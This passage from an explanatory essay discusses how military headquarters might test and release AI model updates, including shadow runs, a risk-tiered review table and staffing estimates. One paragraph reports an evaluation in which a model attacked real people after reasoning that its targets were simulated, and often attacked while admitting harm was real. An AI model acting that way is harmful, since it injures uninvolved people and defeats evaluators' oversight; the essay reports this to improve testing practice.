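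Testers could get better evidence from real work by running the new version on copies of the planners' requests for two weeks while the planners kept using the old one. The testers would then compare the two sets of plans, including whether each model had looked up the bridges. This doubles the computing cost and takes staff time, and two weeks in September would include no freezing weather, so the office would still need its winter problems. The method also works less well for a model that acts on its own, because testers can't let two versions give orders at once. For such a model, the headquarters could give the new version to a few closely watched users first.

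Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. A reviewer who dismisses a failure because the model thought it was in an exercise would be ignoring evidence that it can believe the same thing in a real operation.

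### The military cost of delay

Hegseth's case for speed has some merit. If a monthly update waits eight working days for approval, planners lose more than a third of the time they could have used it before the next one arrives. An enemy may adapt faster than that. Delay can also be more dangerous than release when the update corrects a serious fault in the version in use. Reviewing every update the same way would cause these delays even where a mistake hardly matters, and people would soon look for ways around the review.

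Whether the risk of delay outweighs the risk of a fault depends on what the model is for. A model that summarises routine documents can go out quickly, because the worst likely result is wasted time. A headquarters could sort its releases by what each model is for and how much harm a fault would be likely to do.

| Main danger | Example | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted time | Summaries of routine documents | Automatic tests, one approval | Monthly sample |
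| A failed operation | Convoy planning | Two approvals with separate evidence | Comparison of plans with results |
| Deaths before anyone can check the output | Target identification, agents that act on their own | Two approvals, realistic tests, either reviewer can refuse | A few users first, close monitoring |
| Delay itself | Repair of a security hole under attack | Short test and a temporary waiver | Full review within seven days |

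Suppose a command handles 100 updates a year and spends the full 32 tester-days on each, or 3,200 in total. If 70 of them need one tester-day, 25 need the full 32 and five need 60, the total falls to 1,170. The command could then give the five most dangerous releases almost twice as much attention while using about a third of the staff time overall. Four testers can finish even a 60-tester-day review in 15 working days, which fits within the Pentagon's deadline if they start when the model comes out.

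A programme manager can avoid a second approval by calling an update low-risk, so the reviewer's organisation should assign the risk category. It should base the category on what could go wrong in use, not on how much of the model has changed. A new use should also change the category. If the headquarters connects the convoy model to a system that dispatches trucks without waiting for a planner, the model needs the stricter review before the connection goes live, even if the contractor has not altered it.
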